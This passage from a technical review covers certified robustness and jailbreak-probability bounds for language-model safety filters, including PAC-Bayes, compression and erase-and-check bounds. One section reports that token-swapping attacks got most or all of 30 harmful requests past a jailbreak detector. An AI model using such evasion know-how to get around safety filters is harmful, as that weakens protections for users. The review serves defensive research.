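where A and B are matrices and the token is represented by its embedding (a list of numbers). The attacker can shift every number in every embedding by up to δ. Let a be the largest row sum of absolute values in A, and b the same for B. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most a and adds at most δb. If a is below 1, the error in the state can therefore never exceed

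δb / (1 − a)

With δ = 0.001, b = 1 and a = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 for a prompt of any length. With a = 1.1, it exceeds 4 after 64 tokens and keeps growing.

This bound is correct, but Thapliyal claims more than the proof supports. The paper describes a < 1 as the exact threshold for keeping the error bounded, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Suppose A replaces the first number in the state with twice the second and sets the second to 0. A's largest row sum is 2, yet any error disappears after two steps. The paper also calls its interval calculation exact, but intervals treat the numbers in the state as independent, so they can be loose, as they were for the two cancelling neurons. The certificates are still valid, though more cautious than necessary.

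Thapliyal tested the theorem on a toy classifier for toxic comments with a state of eight numbers. At δ = 0.0001, training with a penalty that pushed a below 1 raised the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate from 41% to 59%. At δ = 0.002, the penalty raised the share from 0% to 13%. A typical one-letter typo moves a word's embedding by more than 0.0001, so the certificates at the smaller δ don't cover it.

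The paper's jailbreak detector is a different, non-linear network, and Thapliyal says the theorem doesn't carry over to it. An attacker who could see only the detector's score got 28 of 30 direct harmful requests past it by swapping tokens, and one with access to the weights succeeded on all 30. Neither attacker got any requests wrapped in role-play templates past it. An earlier gradient attack, limited to small shifts of the embeddings, had failed on all 20 prompts tried, so that test alone would have made the detector look much more robust than it is.

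A simple linear classifier applied to the average of the embeddings matched or beat this detector on every detection measure. The linear classifier also allows certificates, so Thapliyal is mistaken to argue that the state space model is still worth having because only it allows them. If no number in any embedding moves by more than δ, no number in the average does either, so the linear classifier's score changes by at most δ times the sum of its absolute weights. This gives an exact certificate for prompts of any length, but it covers only small shifts of embeddings, not changes to the text.

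### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

UK AISI's Alignment Project asks whether researchers can give "a PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability". It also asks whether telling a model to criticise and check its own output provably improves the bound on the set of safe inputs. The institute lists both among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

PAC-Bayes and compression methods from learning theory bound a model's failure rate using its training examples. The usual sampling bound requires fresh examples, because training may have fitted the model to the ones it used. These methods instead add a penalty for how closely the model could have fitted its training examples.

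A compression bound measures this by the length of the model's description. Suppose a developer can write down the trained model in b bits, using a code fixed before seeing the training prompts. There are then at most 2^b possible models. A model that fails on more than a share ε of prompts has at most a (1 − ε)^n chance of passing n random ones. Adding up these chances over all the models shows, with 95% confidence, that a model with no failures on its n training prompts has a failure rate of at most about

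(0.69·b + 3)/n

Bringing this bound down to 1% takes about 555,000 prompts if the change that safety training makes to an existing model can be described in 1,000 bytes. It takes about 8 trillion if the description has to cover all the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. The scenario approach for non-convex problems uses a related kind of compression, measured in examples instead of bits.

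PAC-Bayes replaces the count of possible models with a measure of how far training moved. The developer chooses a probability distribution over models before seeing the prompts (the prior), and training produces another (the posterior), such as the trained weights with random noise added. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how different the two are. If models drawn from the posterior never fail on the n training prompts, then with 95% confidence their average failure rate is at most about

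(KL + ln(40√n))/n

With 10,000 prompts and a KL divergence of 500, the bound is 5.1%. If training changed nothing, the KL divergence would be 0 and the bound would be 0.08%. The guarantee is for a model drawn at random from the posterior, so a developer who releases one fixed set of weights needs a further argument to apply the bound to them.

Both bounds require independent draws from the distribution that the guarantee covers, so jailbreaks collected by a red team don't qualify. A developer with 10,000 fresh prompts could also test the model on them directly instead, since finding no failures would bound the failure rate at 0.03%. PAC-Bayes or compression bounds would be more useful if fresh examples were scarce, or if the bound helped explain why safety training carries over to new prompts.

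To bound the share of requests that an attacker can jailbreak, a developer would need a certificate for each training request, just as the scenario approach needs one for each sampled picture. Erase-and-check provides such certificates for a filter when the attacker adds a suffix to the request. If a fixed filter flags all of 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of requests from the same source have any suffix of up to 20 tokens that gets past erase-and-check. This bound requires neither PAC-Bayes nor compression, but it covers only the filter. Chen and colleagues expect that certifying a language model's own answers may remain difficult in practice, even with the best bound that smoothing allows.
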